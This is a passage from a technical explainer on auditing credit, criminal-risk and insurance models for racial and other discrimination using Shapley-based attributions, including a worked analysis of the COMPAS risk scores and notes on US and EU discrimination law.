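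The scores had moved only slightly, but several features had similar scores, so small errors were enough to change their order. Explanations for high-confidence predictions were also unstable, and on this dataset they were sometimes less stable than those for uncertain predictions. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over repeated runs. They also compare this spread with reference levels from artificial random rankings to show whether the disagreement is large.

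Stability alone is not enough. A common shortcut is to replace the sample with a few cluster averages, which greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the same credit data, 89 per cent of the resulting explanations had a top three that differed from the explanation based on the full training data by more than the reference level, compared with 6 per cent for ordinary random samples. The clusters describe a different background population, so the software was consistently calculating something slightly different.

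The experiments used marginal removal. Conditional estimators also involve random sampling or training, so an auditor should repeat those too.

### Binning age and merging races

How an attribute is recorded can matter as much as the attribute itself. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used 46,144 census records and a standard tree-based model to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000 a year. They grouped ages into bands, retrained the model and calculated SHAP scores with the usual package.

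For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features. Where it had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Dividing age into fewer bands generally lowered its score, more so for some age groups than for others.

Some of these changes arose because the model was retrained, not just because the explanation changed. But in one case, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed, grouped ages into twelve bands, and replaced each age with the median of its band. One person's score for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first place to fifth.

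The lender's example shows why this happens with conditional scores. When the auditor uses exact ages, an applicant two standard deviations above the average age scores 1.2, and one only 0.1 standard deviations above it scores 0.06. Suppose the auditor instead records only whether each applicant is above or below the average age. Everyone above it then gets the same score, 0.48, which averages out the differences between them.

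Merging categories can completely hide a disparity. Suppose two racial groups of equal size have average predicted probabilities of repayment of 0.70 and 0.50, in a population that averages 0.60. If an analyst merges them, the combined group also averages 0.60, so its group gap is zero. Hwang and colleagues found that putting White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could bring the SHAP importance of race close to zero.

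Splitting an attribute creates a different problem. Software often stores race as several yes/no columns, one for each category, and divides the credit among them. Hwang and colleagues add up the columns' scores to estimate the total for race. Under conditional removal, it is safer to treat the columns as one feature, because their separate scores can add up to too much, as those for age and year of birth did.

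No single encoding suits every audit, because very narrow categories leave too few people in each to estimate an average. *Variable importance without impossible data* cites research that found little benefit from using more than five bands for linear relationships, or more than about ten for mildly curved ones. An auditor can start with the most detailed categories the data support, then repeat the analysis with coarser ones. If the result changes, the report should give both versions.

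### Who chooses the settings

The choices described so far can distort a score by accident. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that a company under audit can also manipulate its attributions deliberately. Auditors should therefore select the people in the dataset, the features, the encodings and the software settings themselves. They need the original records for this, because they cannot undo a merged category if they receive only prepared data. Hwang and colleagues likewise recommend that audits cover how a company prepares its data.

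Auditors can also abuse their choices in the analysis or get them wrong. Writing down the encodings, feature groups and reference level before calculating any scores makes it harder for them to settle on whichever version gives the answer they expect.

### The audit record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The first three items specify the model and exact output being explained, what counts as a feature, and the comparison data. The next four describe the method's removal rule, its sampling, the axioms it satisfies, and its random seeds and error. The last three cover a sanity check, measures of accuracy and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. One such check is to train a model on shuffled outcomes and confirm that the attributions change. If they don't, they cannot reflect what the original model learned.

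The checklist applies to any attribution, so an audit of a protected attribute needs some further entries. For the lender's model, with the original correlation of 0.6, the central part of the record might look like this:

| Entry | Lender's audit |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Points, before any approval cut-off |
| People | 400 applicants, selected by the auditor |
| Source of the attribute | Recorded dates of birth, not guesses |
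| Encoding | Age in years, with a second analysis in ten bands |
| Features | Age, and all credit-history columns as one group |
| Removal rule and estimator | Conditional, Gaussian |
| Group gap | 1.2 points at one standard deviation above average age |
| Conditional score for age | 0.6 at the same age; average absolute score 0.48 |
| Reference level from shuffled ages | 0.08 |
| Marginal score for age | 0 |
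| Classifier using only the outputs | AUC of 0.78 for telling applicants above average age from those below |

The record should also include the estimator's held-out error, an interval for each score, and the number of people in each group. If the lender makes decisions with a cut-off, the record should include each group's approval rate too, since the average number of points can hide a difference in those rates. With the data, code and random seeds, a second auditor could repeat the calculation and check whether a disagreement comes from the model or from the settings.

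## A worked audit: race and the COMPAS risk scores

American courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its formula is secret and reportedly does not include race, yet in one Florida county Black defendants received medium or high scores far more often than White defendants. One group of researchers used conditional attributions to measure how much race influenced these scores and found a large effect. Another group tried to reconstruct the formula and concluded that it need not depend on race.

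### The scores and the records

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The company Northpointe, now called equivant, built the tool around a questionnaire with 137 items, filled in from defendants' answers or criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), the news investigation that made COMPAS famous, reports that race "is not one of the questions." Other items, such as whether a parent ever went to prison, could act as proxies for race. Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, told ProPublica that it is difficult to avoid items correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that omitting them makes the score less accurate. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) adds that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk scores.

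Each defendant gets a score from 1 to 10. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica's journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, so they kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They then looked up each person's criminal record by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their analysis of the general risk score covered 6,172 defendants, of whom 3,175 were Black and 2,103 White.

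### ProPublica's findings and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. For a slightly larger sample, its counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
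| New arrest, among people with a low score | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the first two rows. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge and defended the scores by citing "predictive parity", shown in the third row, which meant that a medium or high score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it had asked whether higher scores were distributed unequally.

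Both sides had the arithmetic right. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that connects these rates. Let $p$ be the share of a group with a new arrest, FPR the rate in the first row, FNR the rate in the second, and PPV the rate in the third. Then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

In ProPublica's data, $p$ was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. A tool with a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent in both groups would still have a false positive rate of 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for White defendants. When $p$ differs between groups, no tool can equalise all three rates if some of its high-risk predictions are right and others are wrong.

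ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression to see whether race predicted a higher score among otherwise similar people. The regression adjusted for sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person had a new arrest. After these adjustments, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score. That figure matches the regression's estimates for a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest, whose chance of such a score is 18 per cent if he is White and 26 per cent if he is Black.

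### Matching defendants instead of running the model

Outsiders cannot run COMPAS, so they cannot feed it altered records. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, used a method that needs only the recorded scores. For a given defendant, let $C_S$ be the cohort of people in the data who match the defendant on every feature in $S$. Let $\hat y_i$ be 1 if person $i$ has a medium or high score, and 0 otherwise. The value function is the cohort's average:

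$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{i\in C_S}\hat y_i$$

This is conditional removal by exact matching, so race can receive a score even though COMPAS reportedly never used it.

Mase and colleagues kept only the Black and White defendants, which left 5,278 people. They described each one with five variables:

- race
- sex
- age, in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45)
- prior offences, in five bands (0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10, more than 10)
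- the current charge, felony or misdemeanour

These categories allow only 120 combinations, with an average of 44 people in each, so matching is practical without the more complicated estimators that detailed data require.

For a 22-year-old Black man with two prior offences and a felony charge, the calculation starts with all 5,278 defendants. If race comes first in the order, the cohort shrinks to the 3,175 who are Black, and the share with a medium or high score rises by about 10 percentage points. If race comes last, the analyst compares everyone who matches him on the other four variables with the Black defendants among them. His score for race is the average change over all possible orders.

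Even with all five variables known, his cohort usually contains other people. The five scores therefore add up to the difference between the cohort's average and the overall average, and do not fully explain his own COMPAS label.

### How much of the gap goes to race

Race had a positive score for every Black defendant and a negative one for every White defendant. The averages were +0.067 and −0.101. Mase and colleagues published the average scores for all five variables, so the rows can be added up:

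| Variable | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.067 | −0.101 | 0.168 | 68% |
| Prior offences | 0.016 | −0.024 | 0.040 | 16% |
| Age | 0.012 | −0.018 | 0.030 | 12% |
| Charge | 0.003 | −0.004 | 0.007 | 3% |
| Sex | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 | Under 1% |
| Total | 0.098 | −0.148 | 0.246 | 100% |

The totals are the differences between groups. Black defendants were 24.6 percentage points more likely than White defendants to have a medium or high score. The difference is nearly the same in ProPublica's larger sample, where 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of White defendants had such scores.

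COMPAS uses information that is missing from these records, such as education and employment, so the other four variables do not determine a defendant's score. If the missing information differs by race, the explanation can attribute its effect to race. The 68 per cent therefore does not mean that race accounts for two thirds of the COMPAS formula.

Age's 12 per cent also does not mean that COMPAS gives age little weight. ProPublica found that age was the strongest predictor of a higher score, with defendants under 25 two and a half times as likely to get one as those aged 25 to 45. But each racial group contains both young and old people, whose positive and negative scores for age largely cancel out, so the averages in the table reflect only the difference in age between the groups.

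The average score for race was also further from zero for men than for women, which the overall averages don't show. It was 0.072 for Black men and 0.045 for Black women, and −0.112 for White men and −0.065 for White women.

### Comparing the labels with new arrests

Cohort Shapley works on any recorded number, so Mase and colleagues repeated the analysis with new arrests in place of the COMPAS labels. They also applied it to the residual, which is 1 for someone who had a low score but a new arrest, −1 for someone who had a medium or high score but no new arrest, and 0 when the label was right. The average scores for race were:

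| What the analysis explains | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | +0.067 | −0.101 |
| New arrest within two years | +0.032 | −0.048 |
| Residual (new arrest minus label) | −0.035 | +0.054 |

The first row shows that a defendant's race is informative about the COMPAS label, and the second shows that it is about half as informative about new arrests. By the additivity axiom, the third row is the second minus the first, apart from rounding. To check whether the results could be due to chance, the researchers recalculated the residual scores 1,000 times with random weights on the defendants. *Variable importance without impossible data*, their 2023 article on the same data, reports that the effects of race were statistically significant and concludes that, by this measure, Black defendants "offend less than predicted".

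Both papers also give −0.035 and 0.054 as the average residuals for Black and White defendants, but these figures are only the part attributed to race. Adding up all five published rows puts Black defendants 0.044 below the overall average residual and White defendants 0.069 above it.

The residual is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a yes-or-no label exaggerates differences in risk. Suppose every Black defendant had a 60 per cent chance of a new arrest and every White defendant a 40 per cent chance. A tool that estimated these chances perfectly and labelled everyone above 50 per cent as a risk would label all the Black defendants and none of the White ones. The average residuals would be −0.4 for Black defendants and +0.4 for White defendants, even though every estimate was correct. Something similar may have happened with COMPAS, since in ProPublica's counts Black defendants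 had new arrests more often than White defendants with the same label.

The cut-off still has consequences for defendants who score above it. When the researchers restricted the analysis to defendants with no new arrest, race again raised the chance of a medium or high score for Black defendants and lowered it for White ones. This agrees with the first row of ProPublica's table.

The comparison also revealed a problem with sex that an auditor who looked only at the labels would have missed. Sex had almost no effect on the labels, with an average score for women of −0.002, compared with −0.085 for new arrests. Women reoffended much less than men, but their COMPAS scores hardly reflected this. ProPublica had also found that, among defendants with high scores, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe offers a separate version of COMPAS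 for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Reconstructing the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to recover part of the formula using the raw scores, which COMPAS converts to the scale from 1 to 10. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the raw score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, their age at first arrest, and several subscales, such as criminal history, education and drug use. According to the guide, only the two age terms can lower the score.

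This allowed the researchers to isolate the effect of age:

1. They plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age. These scores should belong to people with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one. If their subscales are all zero, their scores depend on age alone.
2. They fitted a curve to 100 such people. If the formula were linear in age, as the guide implies, the curve would be a straight line. Instead, the general score fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to age 50, and by 0.021 after that.
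3. They subtracted the curve from everyone's score.
4. They trained four kinds of model to predict what was left from criminal history and age, once with race and once without.

Including race reduced the models' error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 for the linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for the most accurate model, which was based on decision trees. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

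The evidence may not justify the word "weakly". Prediction error is not very sensitive to differences between groups, because most of the error comes from variation within each group. If two groups of equal size differed by a constant 0.2 points, including race would reduce the linear model's error by about as much as it did here. For a defendant under 33, 0.2 points is equivalent to being almost four years younger. The improvement may have other causes, but it is large enough that a meaningful difference is possible.

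The researchers also argued that ProPublica's regression was invalid because it assumed a linear effect of age, but ProPublica used three age bands, which do not assume linearity. A different problem is that the bands treat everyone from 25 to 45 alike. The median ages at assessment, 27 for Black defendants and 33 for White defendants, both fall in the middle band, but the six-year difference corresponds to 0.34 points on the reconstructed curve.

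Northpointe replied that the guide's formula was an informal description and that the transformation of variables was beyond the guide's scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) took this as a sign that their conjecture about age was right. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between the scores and criminal history, but they still lacked the data for the subscales on education, work and drug use.

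Rudin and colleagues tested a rule based on age alone, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White ones. The gap for COMPAS was about 21 points, so age might explain some of the disparity ProPublica found, but this rule does not account for all of it.

### Why both results can hold

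Mase and colleagues used the same three age bands as ProPublica, so their score for race can include age differences within a band. Suppose a tool labels everyone under 30 as a risk and uses no other information. All the defendants are between 25 and 45, and half of them are Black. Of the Black defendants, 60 per cent are under 30, compared with 40 per cent of the White defendants.

If an auditor records only the age band, everyone falls in the same band, so age scores zero. Race scores +0.10 for every Black defendant and −0.10 for every White defendant. As with COMPAS, the sign is the same throughout each group, even though this tool ignores race. If the auditor subtracted the true effect of age from the labels, as Rudin and colleagues tried to do, race would explain none of the remaining variation.

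Better data on age would reduce the score for race but not eliminate it. If the auditor recorded whether each defendant was under 30, race would still score +0.05 and −0.05, because it gets credit in the orders where it comes first. In the COMPAS analysis, race comes first in one order out of five, and those orders contribute about 0.02 to the average of 0.067 for Black defendants.

Mase and colleagues measured how much a defendant's race reveals about the label, given various combinations of four other facts, whereas Rudin and colleagues asked whether race helps to predict the score once age and criminal history are known in detail. These are different questions, so race can reveal a lot about the label and still add very little to a prediction of the score.

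### What the records leave out

Mase and colleagues write that they "do not offer any conclusions on the fairness of the COMPAS algorithm", mainly because missing variables could change the size or even the sign of the effects. The public data contain none of the 12 items in the subscale for education and work, or the 10 for substance abuse. If an auditor could add a defendant's employment, some of the effect now attributed to race would probably be attributed to employment instead. It is harder to say whether it should be, because unemployment may itself result from discrimination. The researchers leave the choice of variables to experts in criminal justice, and whether a disparity is unlawful is a separate question.

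*Variable importance without impossible data* calls the data "likely inadequate" for judging the true merits of COMPAS. Among other problems, the records cover defendants awaiting trial, and critics of ProPublica's analysis have pointed to differences between using the scores before trial and using them for probation or parole decisions. The scores may also contain mistakes. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records and low violence scores, including one with 40 prior charges and the lowest possible score, and they suspect errors in the information entered. Cohort Shapley explains the scores as recorded, so its results would include the effects of any such errors as part of the tool's behaviour.

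Missing variables also weaken a recent study that reached the opposite conclusion to Rudin and colleagues. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) compared Black defendants with similar defendants of other races, using three methods designed to estimate causal effects. Black defendants' risk scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher, depending on the method, and the study concludes that race causes higher scores. But the methods can only account for differences that the data record. Two defendants with the same age and criminal history may have given different answers about work or drugs, and COMPAS uses those answers.

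Even with complete information about the defendants, the outcome data would still be a problem because they record new arrests, not new crimes. Some people who reoffend are never caught, and police may arrest people who have done nothing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in a summary of research on risk-assessment data that arrest rates are racially biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make the same objection and add that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes.

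Unequal arrest rates among reoffenders affect any comparison between the risk labels and new arrests. Suppose 40 per cent of Black defendants and 40 per cent of White defendants reoffend, but police arrest 90 per cent of the Black reoffenders and only 60 per cent of the White ones. The records will show new arrests for 36 per cent of Black defendants and 24 per cent of White defendants. A tool that labels those shares of each group as risky will have an average residual of zero for both groups. It will look unbiased, even though it labels Black defendants as risky 50 per cent more often than White defendants, who reoffend at the same rate.

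Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, warns that testing a model against the same stand-in outcome it was trained to predict can miss this kind of flaw. Coston proposes checking whether the model predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts something it should not measure, such as race. Failing the check would be a reason to reconsider what the model is meant to predict, but passing would not show that arrests are a good measure of crime.

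## From a nonzero score to a finding of discrimination

A nonzero conditional score shows that a protected attribute carries information about a model's outputs, but not why. Suppose an employer ranks applicants for a welding job with the model $f = 2X_1$. The applicants form two racial groups of equal size, and $X_1$ averages 0.3 in one and −0.3 in the other. The group gaps are therefore 0.6 and −0.6 points, and the conditional scores for race are half that, 0.3 and −0.3.

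$X_1$ could be the result of a welding test, which measures a skill the job requires. It could also be the average house price in the applicant's postcode, rescaled to have the same distribution, in which case the employer is using a stand-in for race. The scores for race are the same in both cases, because the Shapley formula depends only on the model's outputs and the joint distribution of the features and race, not on what $X_1$ measures or whether it affects anyone's welding. A nonzero score is therefore a reason to investigate the employer, but it doesn't establish discrimination.

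### Direct use, proxy use and unequal outcomes

A model uses a protected attribute directly if changing the attribute while keeping every other input the same changes the model's output. It uses the attribute by proxy if its output depends on another feature because that feature reveals the attribute. Outcomes are unequal if the outputs differ between groups, whatever the reason.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) illustrates the differences with clerks who set interest rates on loans. Let $\beta_0$ be the base rate, $x_1$ the applicant's relative salary, $x_2$ the wealth of their neighbourhood, and $z$ a number that is positive for White applicants and negative for others. In this example, neighbourhood wealth is related to race, but salary is not.

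| Rule for the interest rate | Direct use | Proxy use | Unequal outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0 - x_1$ | No | No | No |
| $\beta_0 - x_1 - z$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| $\beta_0 - x_1 - x_2$ | No | Yes | Yes |

A trained model can arrive at something like the third rule without anyone intending it. Suppose the clerks followed the second rule, and a lender deletes the race column and trains a linear model on their past decisions. If every variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and neighbourhood and race have a correlation of $r$, the best fit is

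$$\hat y = \beta_0 - x_1 - r\,x_2$$

With $r = 0.6$, an applicant from a neighbourhood one standard deviation wealthier than average pays 0.6 points less, although the clerks never considered neighbourhoods. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination, meaning a change in the influence of features associated with the protected attribute.

Outcomes can also be unequal without proxy use. In a study of graduate admissions, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to departments with lower admission rates. A model of those decisions that used the department would give sex a nonzero conditional score. Grabowicz and colleagues nevertheless consider the department a legitimate feature.

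### How the law classifies them

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker uses a protected attribute, and disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another. Disparate impact can be lawful. The decision-maker can defend the rule as a business necessity, and a challenger can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Sharma notes an argument that lenders need not adopt an alternative if it doesn't meet their business objective, for example because it is less accurate.

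EU law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Neither requires intent to discriminate.

| Audit finding | American law | EU law |
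|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Proxy use | Disparate treatment if intentional, otherwise possible disparate impact | Usually indirect discrimination, but direct if the proxy is inseparable from the attribute |
| Unequal outcomes | Possible disparate impact | Possible indirect discrimination |

In the United States, Regulation B had applied disparate impact to credit through an "effects test" since 1977. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, published a rule that removed the test, effective 21 July. The rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026), the CFPB had never taken this position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it. Venable's *CFPB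 Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact when supervising lenders and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The rule does not end disparate-impact claims against lenders. When the rule came out, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) said it was unclear whether courts would agree with the CFPB. Leung (2026), in a compliance blog, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states whose laws still recognise disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act, a separate statute, also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in 2015.

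A conditional score for race is therefore weaker evidence of discrimination under federal credit law than it was before the rule, because it measures a statistical effect and the CFPB now looks for intent. The score may still help show intent, since a lender that learns that a feature mainly reveals race, and keeps using it without another reason, will find it harder to call the effect accidental.

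European credit law has moved in the opposite direction. Older directives already prohibited direct and indirect discrimination based on race or sex in access to services, including loans. The Consumer Credit Directive, as adopted in 2023, applies from 20 November 2026 and extends the protection to other grounds, including age, religion and disability. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

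### Which features separate the groups

A conditional score for race does not identify the features that connect race to the outputs. *Beyond Demographic Parity* describes a test that can. It defines equal treatment as statistical independence between a model's attributions and the protected attribute $A$:

$$\big(\phi_1(X), \ldots, \phi_d(X)\big) \perp A$$

In other words, the attributions for the model's inputs must have the same joint distribution in every group. To test this, an auditor trains a second model, called an inspector, to guess people's groups from their attributions:

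1. Divide the data into three parts, and train the model on the first. If the model already exists, two parts are enough.
2. Calculate the attributions for people in the second part, leaving out any attribution for $A$ itself, and train the inspector on them.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on the third part, and test whether it differs from 0.5. *Beyond Demographic Parity* recommends the Brunner–Munzel test, which does not assume that the two groups' scores have distributions of the same shape.
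4. If it does differ, examine the inspector to see which attributions it relies on.

Marginal attributions suit this test well, because conditional ones could point the auditor to a feature that the model ignores.

Equal treatment is stricter than equal outcomes. A person's attributions add up to their output minus the average output, so if the attributions have the same joint distribution in both groups, the outputs must too. The reverse is not true. Suppose a lender's score is $X_1 + X_2$, for savings and job history. One group averages 2 on savings and −2 on job history, and the other group has the distributions swapped. Both groups then have the same distribution of scores, so no classifier could tell them apart from the scores alone. But the attributions average 2 and −2 in one group and −2 and 2 in the other, and if the values vary little around these averages, an inspector can separate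 the groups almost perfectly.

The test also did well on simulated data where the researchers knew the answer. They generated 10,000 records with three features, one of which was correlated with the protected attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with the correlation when the outcome depended on that feature, and stayed near 0.5 when it did not. A classifier trained on the features themselves raised a false alarm in the second case, because it detected a difference between the groups that the model did not use.

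The last step needs care. If the model and the inspector are both linear and the features are independent, the inspector's coefficient for feature $i$ is approximately

$$\psi_i \approx \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X_i, A)}{\beta_i \operatorname{var}(X_i)}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight in the model. The coefficient is zero for a feature unrelated to the group, as it should be. But because $\beta_i$ is in the denominator, a feature that the model barely uses can get a very large coefficient. Suppose two features are equally related to race and have weights of 2 and 0.02. The second gets a coefficient 100 times as large, although the first contributes 100 times as much to the gap between the groups. An auditor should therefore also compare each feature's average attribution in the two groups.

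The researchers applied the test to a model that predicted income from American census data, comparing pairs of racial groups and repeating the analysis on 30 random splits of the data. The attributions separated the groups better than the outputs did, and education was among the features that contributed most. The paper calls education a "highly discriminatory proxy", but the test cannot show that it is a proxy. Education differs between racial groups, and it also helps people earn more. Similarly, an inspector would separate the welding applicants equally well whether $X_1$ was a test result or a house price.

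### The distance to a price without proxy discrimination

Records of real outcomes can help to distinguish a relevant feature from a stand-in. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, use records of past insurance claims for this. Let $\mu(x, d)$ be the average cost of insuring people with features $x$ in group $d$. Charging this amount would be direct use of the group. An insurer that ignores the group charges the average cost for everyone with features $x$, which is

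$$\mu(x) = \sum_d \mu(x, d)\,P(d \mid x)$$

The last factor is the probability that someone with features $x$ belongs to group $d$. The price therefore depends on a guess about the person's group, even though the insurer never asked which group they belong to.

To avoid the guess, the insurer can give each group a fixed weight $v_d$ that is the same for every customer. Lindholm and colleagues consider a price free of proxy discrimination if it has the form

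$$\pi^*(x) = c + \sum_d v_d\,\mu(x, d), \qquad v_d \ge 0,\quad \sum_d v_d \le 1$$

The constant $c$ allows prices that are partly or wholly flat, since charging everyone the same amount does not discriminate between customers. The measure of proxy discrimination is the squared distance from the actual price $\pi$ to the nearest price of this form, as a share of the variance of $\pi$:

$$\text{PD}(\pi) = \frac{\min_{c,\,v}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\pi(X) - c - \sum_d v_d\,\mu(X, d)\big)^2\Big]}{\operatorname{Var}(\pi(X))}$$

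It ranges from 0 to 1, and an auditor can calculate it from recorded prices without access to the insurer's model.

In Lindholm and colleagues' main example, $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person with value $X$ belongs to group 1 with probability $X$. The average cost is $0.5 + X$ in group 0 and $1.5 + X$ in group 1. Three prices that all average 1.5 give these results:

| Price | Average, group 0 | Average, group 1 | Conditional score for being in group 1 | PD |
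|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + X$ | 1.33 | 1.67 | 0.08 | 0 |
| $0.5 + 2X$ | 1.17 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 1/4 |
| $3X$ | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 4/9 |

Within each group, the cost rises by 1 as $X$ goes from 0 to 1, and the first price rises by the same amount. The second price, which is calculated without regard to group, rises twice as fast because people with a high $X$ are more likely to belong to the costlier group. The difference between the two prices has the same variance as $X$, so $\text{PD} = \operatorname{Var}(X)/\operatorname{Var}(2X) = 1/4$. The third price is even higher for people with a high $X$, but it doesn't predict costs any better.

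The first row shows that a price can have a nonzero conditional score but no proxy discrimination by this measure. Group 1 pays more on average only because its members tend to have higher values of $X$, which raise costs in both groups.

The measure can also be divided among features. Let $\Lambda(x)$ be the difference between a person's price and the nearest price without proxy discrimination. Under the second price, someone with $X = 0.9$ pays 2.3 instead of 1.9, so $\Lambda = 0.4$. The value function is the variance of this difference that a set of features explains:

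$$w(S) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\Lambda(X) \mid X_S]\big)$$

The Shapley values of $w$, divided by the variance of the price, add up to PD. The method applies conditional removal to the suspicious part of the price instead of the whole price, so a feature with a large share may be acting as a proxy. Lindholm and colleagues used the method on a real car-insurance dataset that included ethnicity. They found substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group, and the effect was heavier for some subgroups, such as younger drivers of one ethnicity.

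EU law makes a similar distinction for insurers. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment still allow insurers to use factors correlated with sex, such as a car's engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right.

Any bias in the cost records carries over into the measure. If an insurer investigates one group's claims more harshly and pays fewer of them, both $\mu(x, d)$ and the nearest "free" price will contain that bias. Estimating $\mu(x, d)$ also requires data on the protected attribute for at least some customers.

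PD can also be zero when a price depends on a guess about the group. Suppose people with a high $X$ are less likely to belong to the costlier group, with probability $0.75 - 0.5X$. Ignoring the group now gives a price of $1.25 + 0.5X$. PD is zero because this price is halfway between $1 + X$ and a flat price of 1.5. Lindholm and colleagues mention a stricter version for prices known to come from ignoring the group. It sets $c$ to zero and requires the weights to add up to 1, so it would detect the guess.

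### How much one feature reveals

Sharma's test checks each feature separately for values that strongly indicate membership of a group. It needs neither a model nor records of outcomes. Sharma works for Upstart, which as a lender has an interest in how regulators define a proxy, though the paper presents the views as Sharma's own.

Let $\pi$ now stand for the base rate, the group's share of all applicants, and let $R$ be a range of values of the feature $X$. The test flags the feature as a proxy if

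$$\max_R\,P(A = 1 \mid X \in R) \ge T, \qquad T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

$B$ is a Bayes factor. It specifies how many times more common the values in $R$ must be among members of the group than among other people. A threshold that depends on the base rate demands equally strong evidence for every group. A fixed threshold does not, as a comparison for $B = 19$ shows:

| Base rate | Threshold $T$ for $B = 19$ | Bayes factor needed to reach a fixed 95% |
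|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.37 | 614 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 4.75 |

For a group that makes up half of all applicants, $T = 9.5/(0.5 + 9.5) = 0.95$. For a group that makes up 3 per cent, $T = 0.57/(0.97 + 0.57) \approx 0.37$. A postcode area where 40 per cent of applicants belong to the smaller group would therefore count as a proxy, but it would not count under a fixed threshold of 95 per cent.

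The analyst has to divide a numerical feature such as income into ranges. Wide ranges can hide a small cluster of members, while narrow ones produce false alarms. If 100,000 applicants were divided into ranges of ten, one or two ranges would contain at least four members of the 3 per cent group by chance, enough to exceed the threshold. Sharma recommends confidence intervals that allow for the number of ranges tested.

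No regulator has set a value for $B$. Sharma suggests comparing a feature with ones that lenders have already reviewed and accepted, such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. This gives lenders a practical reference point but makes existing practice the standard. If an accepted feature reveals a lot about race, a new one that reveals just as much can still pass.

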